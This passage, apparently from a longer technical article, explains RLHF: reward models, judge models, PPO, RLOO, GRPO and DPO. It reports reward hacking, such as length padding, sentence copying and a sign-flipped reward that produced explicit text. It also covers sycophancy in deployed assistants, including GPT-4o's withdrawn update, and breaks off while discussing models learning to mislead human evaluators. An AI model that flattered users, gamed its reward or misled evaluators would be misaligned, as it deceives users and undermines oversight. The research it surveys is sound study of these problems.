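The theorem assumes unlimited data in which every pair of replies comes up equally often. Real data don't meet these conditions. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a policy can produce endlessly many replies, and it changes as the data come in.

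Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose a partial remedy, in which the reward model predicts a spread of scores for each reply. One version is Thurstone's law with a separate spread for every item and no correlation between items. They tested the idea on Bai and colleagues' data, hiding whether a worker had judged helpfulness or harmlessness. The test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply, and counted how often a reward model scored the harmful reply above a safe one.

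| Reward model | Trained on | Harmful reply scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Spread of scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Spread of scores, using the low end | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from rewarding each reply by the bottom 1% of its predicted spread of scores, which penalises replies that some judges would love and others would hate. Predicting the spread didn't help by itself. The figures describe scores for prepared pairs of replies, not how a trained chatbot behaves.

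### Models as judges

Many developers now replace some or all of the labellers with a language model. In AI feedback, the model picks the better of two replies according to written criteria, and developers train an ordinary reward model on its choices. Anthropic made the approach well known in 2022 with constitutional AI, in which the criteria were a short list of principles. AI labels are cheap, and developers can change the standard by editing the criteria. But labels from one model share that model's biases, so collecting more of them does not average the biases out.

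A judge that only names a winner also doesn't show how divided people would be. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) instead trains judge models to write the probability that people prefer one of two replies, and rewards them using the Brier score or a logarithmic score.

Developers can also skip the separate scoring layer and use a generative reward model, which writes an assessment of a reply and ends with a grade or verdict. It can work through a calculation before judging the reply, but it must generate text for every reply it scores. It can also reach the right verdict for bad reasons. *R-Align* (2026) compares generative reward models by the quality of the policies they train. Policy quality correlated only weakly (0.37) with accuracy on HelpSteer3, a set of preference data, but strongly (0.95) with a measure that also takes the model's reasons into account. However, all the models had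 accuracies between 73% and 76%, and a range that narrow would make almost any correlation with accuracy look weak.

Rubrics break the judgment into smaller questions. For a request about a painkiller, a rubric might require the reply to state the maximum daily dose, warn against combining the drug with certain medicines and stay under 200 words. A judge model checks each item, and the reward is the weighted share of items that the reply satisfies. This reward is easier to inspect than a single score, but it doesn't measure anything the rubric leaves out. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) classifies the ways rubric-based judging fails on RewardBench 2 and tests an alternative that gives the judge reusable written guidance, developed on 500 of the benchmark's cases.

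### Accuracy on benchmarks

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, most of them real user requests that its makers had not previously released. Except in one category, a reward model has to give the single correct reply a higher score than three wrong ones, so guessing earns 25%. The exception, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. There the model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring red over green. Malik and colleagues published these results in 2025:

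| Model | Average | Factuality | Precise instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit, 72 billion parameters (judge) | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge) | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 (judge) | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |

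A small specialised model had the best average, but Gemini, a general-purpose model acting as judge, was well ahead in maths. Stronger general models released since then would probably score higher. Scores were lowest on instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". A short program can check those perfectly, which is a good reason to use RLVR there instead of a reward model.

A reward model that can pick the correct reply may still be poor at predicting which reply people prefer. *DualEval* (2026) tests two reward models on pairs of replies where people had clearly preferred one. A publicly available model picked the preferred reply 57% of the time for coding, 71% for maths and 60% for general requests. With 195 coding pairs, 57% is barely distinguishable from chance. A proprietary model reached 74%, 88% and 74%, but its developers ran the test.

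### From an accurate reward model to a good policy

A reward model's benchmark accuracy can be a poor predictor of the quality of the policy trained with it. In 2024, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reported that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results after RLHF.

Malik and colleagues compared two ways of using a reward model. In one, best-of-N sampling, a fixed policy writes several replies and the reward model picks one. They had 113 reward models choose among 16 replies per prompt, on tests that included maths, coding and factual questions. The correlation between the models' RewardBench 2 scores and their results on these tests was 0.87.

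They then trained policies by PPO with 17 of the reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The worst reward models gave poor results, but any reward model with a benchmark score between 49.8 and 68.5 raised the policy's average to about 60, provided that it had started from the same base model as the policy and had been trained on the same kind of prompts used for PPO. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did not meet these conditions and hardly improved the policy.

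This may be partly because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, while PPO also uses their size. A reward model that gives a good reply 1.001 and a bad one 1.000 ranks them correctly, but the difference gives PPO almost no training signal. Malik and colleagues cite earlier work which found that both the accuracy and the variance of the scores affect RLHF.

Errors also differ in how much harm they do. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some wrong rankings are harmless to the policy, or even help it, while plain accuracy counts every error equally. Its corrected measures usually predicted the trained model's performance better than accuracy did, though the relationship was sometimes still weak. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) gives an example of a harmful error in its comparison of reward models of different sizes. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy raised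 its reward mainly by writing longer replies. With a 72-billion-parameter one, reply length stayed much more stable, and the policy scored about 3% higher on a mathematics competition. The comparison also found that a higher RewardBench score did not always mean a better policy.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) claims that scores on a benchmark using individual users' criteria match policy quality much more closely, but other groups would need to confirm this on their own training runs. For now, Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a top-scoring reward model and train their own version from the same model family as the policy, instead of downloading that model.

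## Optimising the policy against the reward model

A reward model only scores replies, so training has to change the policy to make high-scoring replies more likely. Developers have to choose how much the policy may change. If it changes too much, it writes text unlike anything the labellers judged, and the reward model's scores for that text are unreliable.

### The objective and its exact solution

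RLHF usually handles this trade-off with the following objective:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is a reply drawn from the policy π, r is the reward model's score, and π_ref is the reference model. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the policy's replies. It is zero when the policy and the reference model assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy favours replies that the reference model rarely produces. The coefficient β sets how heavily the objective penalises this divergence.

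For any single prompt, the policy that maximises this objective has an exact formula:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

In words, multiply each reply's reference probability by exp(reward/β), then divide by the sum of these products, Z, so that the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best policy, take logarithms and rearrange:

r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

Substituting this for the reward in the objective cancels π_ref and leaves

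β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the second term is zero, which happens only when π equals π\*.

Suppose a prompt has just three possible replies, A, B and C, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
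| Best policy, β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| Best policy, β = 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1.76 | 0.92 |
| Always C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.61 |

For β = 1, the products are 0.5 × 1, 0.3 × 2.72 and 0.2 × 7.39, which add up to 2.79. Dividing each product by that sum gives the second row. The objective is then 1.35 − 0.32 = 1.03. Always answering C would give the highest reward but an objective of only 0.39, lower than the 0.70 of a model with no further training.

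The formula multiplies the odds between two replies by exp(reward difference/β). Adding a constant to every reward therefore has no effect, so it doesn't matter that comparisons don't determine the zero point. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A reply with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability, whatever its reward.

If 73% of judges prefer one reply to another, the exact solution at β = 1 multiplies the odds of the preferred reply over the other by 2.7, which equals the judges' odds. Developers often set β much lower. At 0.03, a value from one of the experiments below, the same preference multiplies the odds by more than 10¹⁴, so the exact solution would put nearly all the probability on the few highest-scoring replies. The resulting probabilities reflect reward instead of how often text occurs, which is one reason to expect RLHF to disturb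 calibration.

Nobody can apply the formula directly, because Z is a sum over every possible reply. GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10¹¹³ possible passages of only 24 tokens. Developers instead sample replies from the policy and improve it gradually.

### The KL penalty on GPT-2

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) brought this objective to large pre-trained language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They used PPO to train a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, with a KL penalty taken from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues. Labellers saw four outputs at a time and picked the best.

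In two of the tasks, the model continued an excerpt from a book, and labellers picked the happiest or the most vividly descriptive continuation. After 5,000 such choices, labellers preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. The labellers judged only style, so the researchers relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

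When a policy was trained to score highly on an automatic sentiment classifier without the penalty, its output became incoherent. It answered quite different prompts with the same string of words, which included "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier rated this text 99.97% likely to be positive. A bonus for variety changed some of the words, but the output was still gibberish.

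Choosing β was difficult because runs with the same β sometimes ended at quite different distances from the original model. In some experiments the researchers therefore set a target for the distance and let β vary. They raised β by at most 2% per update when the KL divergence was above the target, and lowered it when the divergence was below. The target for happy text was 10 nats (units based on natural logarithms), which means that a typical continuation was about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as likely under the new policy as under the old one.

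The other two tasks were summarising news articles and Reddit posts, with 60,000 labels each. The policies learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which they did 98% of the time for news and 71% for Reddit, usually skipping greetings and other preamble. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit, but they liked the first three sentences of the source even better.

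Copying does help accuracy, because a sentence taken from the source usually remains true. When Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries for each task, 29 of the news summaries and 26 of the Reddit ones contained only supported statements, compared with 19 and 8 for a supervised model. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. The researchers also suspected that some labellers just checked for copied text, which is quick to do. Some of the human summaries were also easy to beat. One Reddit user had written "Emma music gud yes very love magic" to sum up a long post about a favourite musician.

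The KL penalty can keep text fluent, but it cannot detect that the reward is wrong, as a programming error in the same project showed. A code change flipped the sign of the reward, so training favoured whatever labellers liked least. This alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the error also flipped the sign of the KL term, so training pushed the policy towards low ratings while keeping its text close to natural language. In the three-reply example, negating the rewards at β = 1 raises the probability of A, the worst reply, from 0.50 to 0.78. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy soon wrote nothing else, even for innocent prompts. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished.

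### Policy gradients

A policy gradient estimates how to change the policy's parameters from samples and their rewards alone. The simplest version, REINFORCE, dates from 1992 and rests on one identity:

gradient of the average reward = average of R(y) × ∇ log π(y)

R(y) is the reward for a sampled reply, minus its KL penalty, and ∇ log π(y) is the change in the parameters that most increases the log-probability of that reply. The program samples some replies, scores them and makes each one more likely in proportion to its reward. It uses only the reward model's score, not how the model computed it, so a person or a unit test could supply the score instead.

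The estimate is right on average but can be very noisy. If the rewards for A, B and C were 10, 11 and 12, every sampled reply would become more likely, including A. Over many samples, the larger increases for C would outweigh the smaller ones for A and B, but a small batch that happened to contain only A would push the policy towards its worst reply.

Subtracting a baseline from each reward fixes this. If the baseline is the average reward, which is 0.7 for the reference model in the original example, then A gets −0.7, B gets 0.3 and C gets 1.3, so sampling A now lowers A's probability. These differences are called advantages, and they stay the same if all the rewards rise by 10. Subtracting a baseline doesn't bias the estimate as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the sampled reply. Probabilities always sum to 1, so the average of ∇ log π(y) over the policy's own replies is zero, and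 it remains zero when multiplied by a constant baseline.

### One iteration of PPO

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed PPO for simulated robots and Atari games. In RLHF, PPO usually treats each token as a separate action and the text so far as the situation. It needs up to four models in memory:

- the policy
- the frozen reference model
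- the reward model
- a value model, or critic, which predicts at each token how much reward is still to come

Training changes only the policy and the critic. One iteration goes as follows.

1. **Sample.** The policy writes a reply to each prompt in a batch, and the program stores the probability of every token. Ziegler and colleagues used batches of 512 for summaries.
2. **Score.** The reward model reads each finished reply and returns one number, which the program credits to the last token.
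3. **Add the KL cost.** For each token, the program subtracts β times the log of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's. With β = 0.1, a token with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 costs 0.07. A token that the policy finds less likely than the reference model does earns a small credit. Over a whole reply, these logs add up to log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), the quantity whose average is the KL divergence.
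4. **Estimate the advantages.** If the critic predicts 0.8 before a token and 0.3 after it, that token has apparently made things worse by 0.5, apart from its own KL cost. The method, generalised advantage estimation, adds the surprises at later tokens, with a weight that shrinks by a factor λ at each step. When λ is 0, the advantage depends heavily on the critic's predictions. When λ is 1, it equals the reward that actually followed minus the critic's prediction before the token, which is noisier but less biased.
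5. **Update.** The program adjusts the policy to favour tokens with positive advantages, within the limits described below, and trains the critic to predict better. It usually goes over the batch several times (four in Ziegler and colleagues' runs) before it discards the batch and samples new replies.

The reuse in the last step saves sampling, but it creates a problem. After the first adjustment, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the replies, and repeated updates on old samples can go badly wrong. PPO therefore tracks the ratio ρ between a token's current probability and its probability at sampling time, and maximises

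min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where A is the advantage, ε is a small number such as 0.2, and "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit.

Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 at sampling time. If its advantage is positive, the objective rises with the probability up to 0.12 and is flat above that, where the token no longer contributes to the gradient. If its advantage is negative, the objective is flat below 0.08. Taking the minimum matters when the probability has moved in the wrong direction. For example, if it has fallen to 0.05 despite a positive advantage, the unclipped term is smaller than the clipped one, so the minimum selects it and the gradient still raises the probability.

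Clipping limits how far each step can move the policy from the version that generated the current batch, but many small steps can still lead far from the starting point. The KL penalty penalises the policy's total distance from the reference model.

On seven simulated-robot tasks, clipping clearly helped. Schulman and colleagues scaled the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best run scored 1. Clipping at ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without any limit on the updates, the average was −0.39, because training on one task ended far below the random policy. A KL penalty between successive policies averaged at most 0.74.

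### Doing without the critic

Unlike those robots, a language model doesn't start from random behaviour. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued that this makes much of PPO unnecessary. A fine-tuned model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so wild updates are rare. In their runs, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and turning it off did no harm. Rewards were highest with λ = 1 and fell steadily as they lowered λ, so the bias from using the critic to reduce noise outweighed the benefit.

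They also questioned the practice of treating every token as a separate action. The reward model scores only the whole reply, and the next situation is always just the old text plus the new token. Their alternative, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), treats the whole reply as one action. The policy writes *k* replies to the same prompt, and the baseline for each reply is the average reward of the others:

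advantage of reply i = Rᵢ − average reward of the other k − 1 replies

If four replies receive rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0, the best has an advantage of 2 − 2/3 = 1.33, the middle two have 0, and the worst has −1.33. Each reply's baseline is the average reward of the other three, and leaving out its own reward keeps the estimate unbiased, as *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) also notes. RLOO keeps the reward model and the KL penalty but drops the critic, the clipping and the token-level advantages. Its main extra demand is the time needed to generate several replies per prompt.

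Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, also takes its baseline from a group of replies but stays closer to PPO. It drops the critic and keeps the clipped ratio. It also divides by the spread of the group's rewards:

advantage of reply i = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

For rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0, the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Every token in a reply gets the same advantage. GRPO normally adds the KL penalty directly to the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. *DeepSeekMath* estimates the KL divergence at each token with a formula that, unlike the plain log ratio, is never negative.

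Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, rewards of 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 and 0 give the same advantages as 2, 1, 1 and 0. With RLOO, the first set's advantages would be a hundred times smaller than the second's. GRPO can therefore turn a negligible difference between scores into a full-sized update. This is harmless if the difference is real, but it may be noise, either in the reward model's scores or in outcomes that depend partly on luck. If all the rewards in a group are equal, the group doesn't contribute to the update in either method, except through the KL term.

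GRPO is appealing partly because it saves memory. According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), PPO keeps the policy, the reference model and the critic in memory, along with whatever supplies the reward, while GRPO does without the critic. In exchange, developers often sample far more replies per prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 for each mathematics question, with a KL coefficient of 0.04. It made only one update per batch, so the ratio ρ was always 1 at each update and clipping had no effect.

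Later projects differ on whether to keep the KL penalty. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026), which trains a language model on the game of Go, keeps it. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) leaves it out and takes its reward from a rule-based check of mathematical answers. There is less reason for the penalty with such a check, because unusual wording alone doesn't make the check unreliable, as it can with a reward model's score.

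*DeepSeekMath* also reports that after reinforcement learning, a majority vote over several sampled answers was right more often, but the chance that at least one of the answers was right did not improve. The training seems to have made correct answers more frequent without adding ones that the model could not already produce. The exact solution above works the same way, since it only reweights the reference model's replies. However, the result comes from one 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 144,000 questions, and the researchers thought their simple sampling method might explain it.

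### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the sampling as well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same exact solution but read it backwards. If a reward determines the best policy, then a policy also determines the reward for which it would be best:

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

Z is still impossible to compute. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for every reply to a prompt, so it cancels. In the table above, with β = 1, the log ratio is 0.97 for C and −0.03 for B. The difference is 1, which matches the difference between their rewards of 2 and 1.

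Putting these differences into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)))

Training on this loss looks like ordinary supervised learning. The program takes a recorded comparison, computes the probability of both replies under the policy and the reference model, and updates the policy, raising the log-probability of the chosen reply and lowering that of the rejected one. Training uses no separate reward model or critic, and the policy doesn't generate any text. As in reward-model training, pairs that the policy ranks wrongly count most. This weighting seems essential, since a version without it could make the model degenerate.

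Rafailov and colleagues proved that this form can represent any reward consistent with the Bradley–Terry model, up to a constant for each prompt. DPO therefore has the same ideal solution as RLHF with a KL penalty. It also makes the same assumptions about judges, including that their preferences fit on a single scale and that judgments from people who disagree can be pooled.

With limited data, the two methods can produce different policies. PPO uses the reward model to score replies sampled from the current policy, and it can use prompts that nobody has labelled. Standard DPO learns only from a fixed set of pairs, and its loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two replies have changed relative to each other. Suppose the chosen reply falls from a probability of 0.3 to 0.2 while the rejected one falls from 0.2 to 0.05. With β = 1, the policy's implied preference for the chosen reply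 rises from 50% to 73%, and the loss improves. But the 0.25 of probability that the two replies lost has gone to other replies, which the labellers may never have seen.

### DPO compared with PPO

In Rafailov and colleagues' own experiments, DPO did better than PPO. When they trained models to write positive film reviews, a task with a known reward, DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at the same KL divergence, even when PPO used the true reward. On Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, the rates were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO.

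The result of comparing DPO's summaries directly with PPO's depends heavily on the judge. People preferred DPO's summary 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose it 47% of the time when asked only which summary better summarised the important points, and 54% when also asked which was more concise. The researchers reasonably adopted the second prompt, which matched people better, but adding that one question changed GPT-4's result by about as much as the margin between the methods.

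The dialogue experiment has no proper PPO result. Rafailov and colleagues tried a publicly available PPO model but couldn't find a prompt or sampling temperature that made it better than Pythia-2.8B, the pre-trained model they used as the starting point for DPO. As a substitute, they had a reward model pick the best of 128 replies, and DPO did about as well.

Ahmadian and colleagues trained all the methods on the same data. GPT-4 compared the outputs with reference texts, which were human-written summaries for the Reddit task and the labellers' preferred replies for the dialogues:

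| Method | Reddit summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 replies per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RLOO, 2 replies per prompt | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

DPO is far ahead of PPO on dialogue and slightly behind on summaries, while RLOO beats both in every comparison. But the PPO runs look doubtful. In the Llama dialogues, PPO's replies averaged only 16 tokens, compared with 61 for RLOO with four replies and 104 for DPO, so PPO had probably settled on very short answers. A better-tuned run might have done much better. The choice of judge may also have favoured the longer replies, because Rafailov and colleagues had found that GPT-4 rated long, repetitive summaries more highly than people did. Ahmadian and colleagues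 did not check their results with human judges.

The results for RLOO are stronger evidence that online reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns from its own current outputs, can beat DPO. One possible reason is that these outputs stay up to date as the policy changes, and *DeepSeekMath* tests this more cleanly. It fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on correct answers, taken either from the original model or from the model as it changed. The two versions did about equally well at first, but the one with fresh answers later did clearly better. DPO on a fixed dataset also learns from old answers, though developers can reduce this disadvantage by collecting new pairs between rounds.

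These comparisons used models of at most 7 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about the largest current systems. Lambert thinks reinforcement learning still wins out over simpler methods such as DPO, despite needing far more infrastructure, but he says the benefit is hard to quantify. The 2026 recipes he describes rely heavily on reinforcement learning. Several developers now use it extensively to train separate specialist models, then train one final model to reproduce all their skills. Kimi K3 used nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4 used more than ten.

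## What happens when the reward model is wrong

Suppose the longer reply in the labellers' comparisons was usually the more informative one. The reward model may then learn to score longer replies higher. This helps early in training, when the policy adds useful detail to replies that were too short. Later, the policy pads replies that were already complete, so the score keeps rising while the replies get worse. This is over-optimisation, an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

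Random errors in the scores do less damage. If a score is true quality plus independent noise, selecting high scores also favors replies whose noise happens to be positive. When quality and noise follow normal curves with the same variance, a reply that scores 2 points above average has a true quality only 1 point above average, in expectation. But a higher score still means a better reply on average, so this kind of noise can explain gains smaller than the scores suggest, but not a decline in quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) attributes the decline mainly to replies unlike those in the reward model's training data, as in the length example.

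### The gold reward model

Tracking true quality throughout training would take a huge number of human judgments. Gao and colleagues therefore used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the higher-scoring reply as preferred. They then trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these pairs. Finally, they optimised a policy against each proxy, using PPO or best-of-n sampling, and recorded how the gold score changed.

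They measured how far the policy had moved by *d*, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. The divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change, so its root behaves more like an ordinary distance. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The gain in gold score, R, fitted these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b × log d)

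The constants *a* and *b* differ between the two methods. Roughly, *a* describes the early gain and *b* how fast the proxy's errors reduce it. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the best-of-n gain is 0.75 at a distance of 1, peaks at 1 when the distance is 2 (the best of about 148 replies), and returns to zero at 4. The reinforcement-learning curve bends more gently, because log d grows more slowly than d, and peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). Its formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where the slope becomes infinite.

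Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it up to n = 60,000. Bigger proxies reached higher gold scores. For reinforcement learning, *a* was about the same for every proxy size, while *b* shrank smoothly as the proxy grew. More comparisons also helped, although proxies of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, but collecting four times as many improved it substantially.

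A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence from the starting policy. KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods, though, because PPO diverged much further than best-of-n for a similar improvement.

### Later tests of the curves

Those experiments used GPT-3 models, and Gao and colleagues found no tidy formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they argue, the attainable gain is roughly proportional to

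√(the smaller of K and log M)

The reasoning treats training as picking the best of many random draws using noisy comparisons. A policy that stays close to its starting point can't be very selective, and a limited set of comparisons can identify only a limited number of good replies. Gains therefore rise with √K, as in the earlier work, until they reach a ceiling set by the number of comparisons. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises that ceiling by only about 12%.

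Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxy models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. But they used best-of-n and a direct reweighting of replies, so the result does not confirm the older curve for PPO. The formula also describes a ceiling, while Gao and colleagues' curves describe the fall after the peak.

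There is less evidence for the exact shape of that fall. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) relates gold scores to the sizes of the policy and the judge, but excludes its KL curves from the evidence because the researchers couldn't fully reconstruct how they had processed the distances. The general pattern seems better supported. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes it as consistent across training methods and model sizes, and Aouad and colleagues cite work that found the same rise and fall in direct preference optimisation.

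### Sycophancy

In all these experiments the gold model is right by definition. Real labellers make mistakes, and a reward model that matches their judgements perfectly will reproduce those mistakes. One likely mistake is favouring replies that agree with the user. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to do this at the expense of truth or sound advice.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) reports sycophancy in all five assistants tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop for Llama 2.

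To see whether labellers had encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 of Bai and colleagues' helpfulness comparisons in terms of 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful. They used these features to predict the labellers' choices. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, but no feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen.

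The reward model behind Claude 2 had a similar mixture of preferences. When a user stated a misconception, it scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher still, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply scored higher 45% of the time. Sycophantic feedback increased during reinforcement learning against this model, while best-of-n sampling against it made some other forms of sycophancy less common.

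*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the exact solution of the RLHF objective to work out when optimisation increases sycophancy. Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and every agreeing reply scores 1 point more than every correction. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 2.7, so the rate rises to 40%. With β = 0.5, it rises to 65%. A model that initially agrees only 1% of the time would reach just 3% and 7%, so the risk is fairly small when the starting model reliably gives the right answer. If scores vary among agreeing replies and among corrections, the change depends on the average of exp(reward/β) in each group. A few agreeing replies with extremely high scores can therefore increase sycophancy even if corrections score better on average.

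### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Unlike labellers, who follow instructions, users can click thumbs-up or thumbs-down for any reason. In April 2025 OpenAI added those clicks to the reward for an update of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and released the update on 24 and 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

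OpenAI's first explanation, reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account adds that several changes that each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI published no experiment that separates the effect of user feedback from that of the other changes.

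The account is more informative about why testing failed. The update scored well on standard evaluations, and users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and relied on the scores and user feedback. User trials of this kind can hardly detect sycophancy, because sycophantic answers tend to please users. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when user trials look good.

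### Sycophancy before preference training

It doesn't follow that preference training is where sycophancy comes from. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured it after each training stage of three open models: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion). These are the averages over the three models, in percent:

| Behaviour | Pre-trained | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
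|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when challenged | 67.8 | 54.9 | 52.3 | 52.1 |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 71.7 | 85.4 | 88.5 | 92.9 |
| Validates the user, avoids direct advice or accepts a doubtful premise | 47.2 | 78.3 | 78.6 | 78.4 |

Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 points on average. The biggest late increase was 11.7 points, for OLMo 3 on opinions during its final stage of RLVR.

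This is the best evidence so far against treating RLHF as the main cause, but it has two large gaps. Other language models wrote much of the fine-tuning data, and those models had been through preference training, so human approval may have shaped the data indirectly. The preference stage also used direct preference optimisation or a relative of it, so the results provide little evidence about a policy that keeps generating new replies to score well on a reward model. In all three models' preference data, the chosen replies also scored as more sycophantic than the rejected ones on Yang and colleagues' internal measure.

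*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports a different starting point for sycophancy. Across 13 checkpoints, pre-trained models rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected, while every model with further training did so. Pre-trained models are not trained to hold conversations, so the format of the test may have affected this result a lot. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of the further-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

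### Wrong answers that look right

An evaluator who checks answers carefully should be harder to please than a user who clicks a thumbs-up button. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested evaluators who earned more for correct verdicts. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests.

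| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
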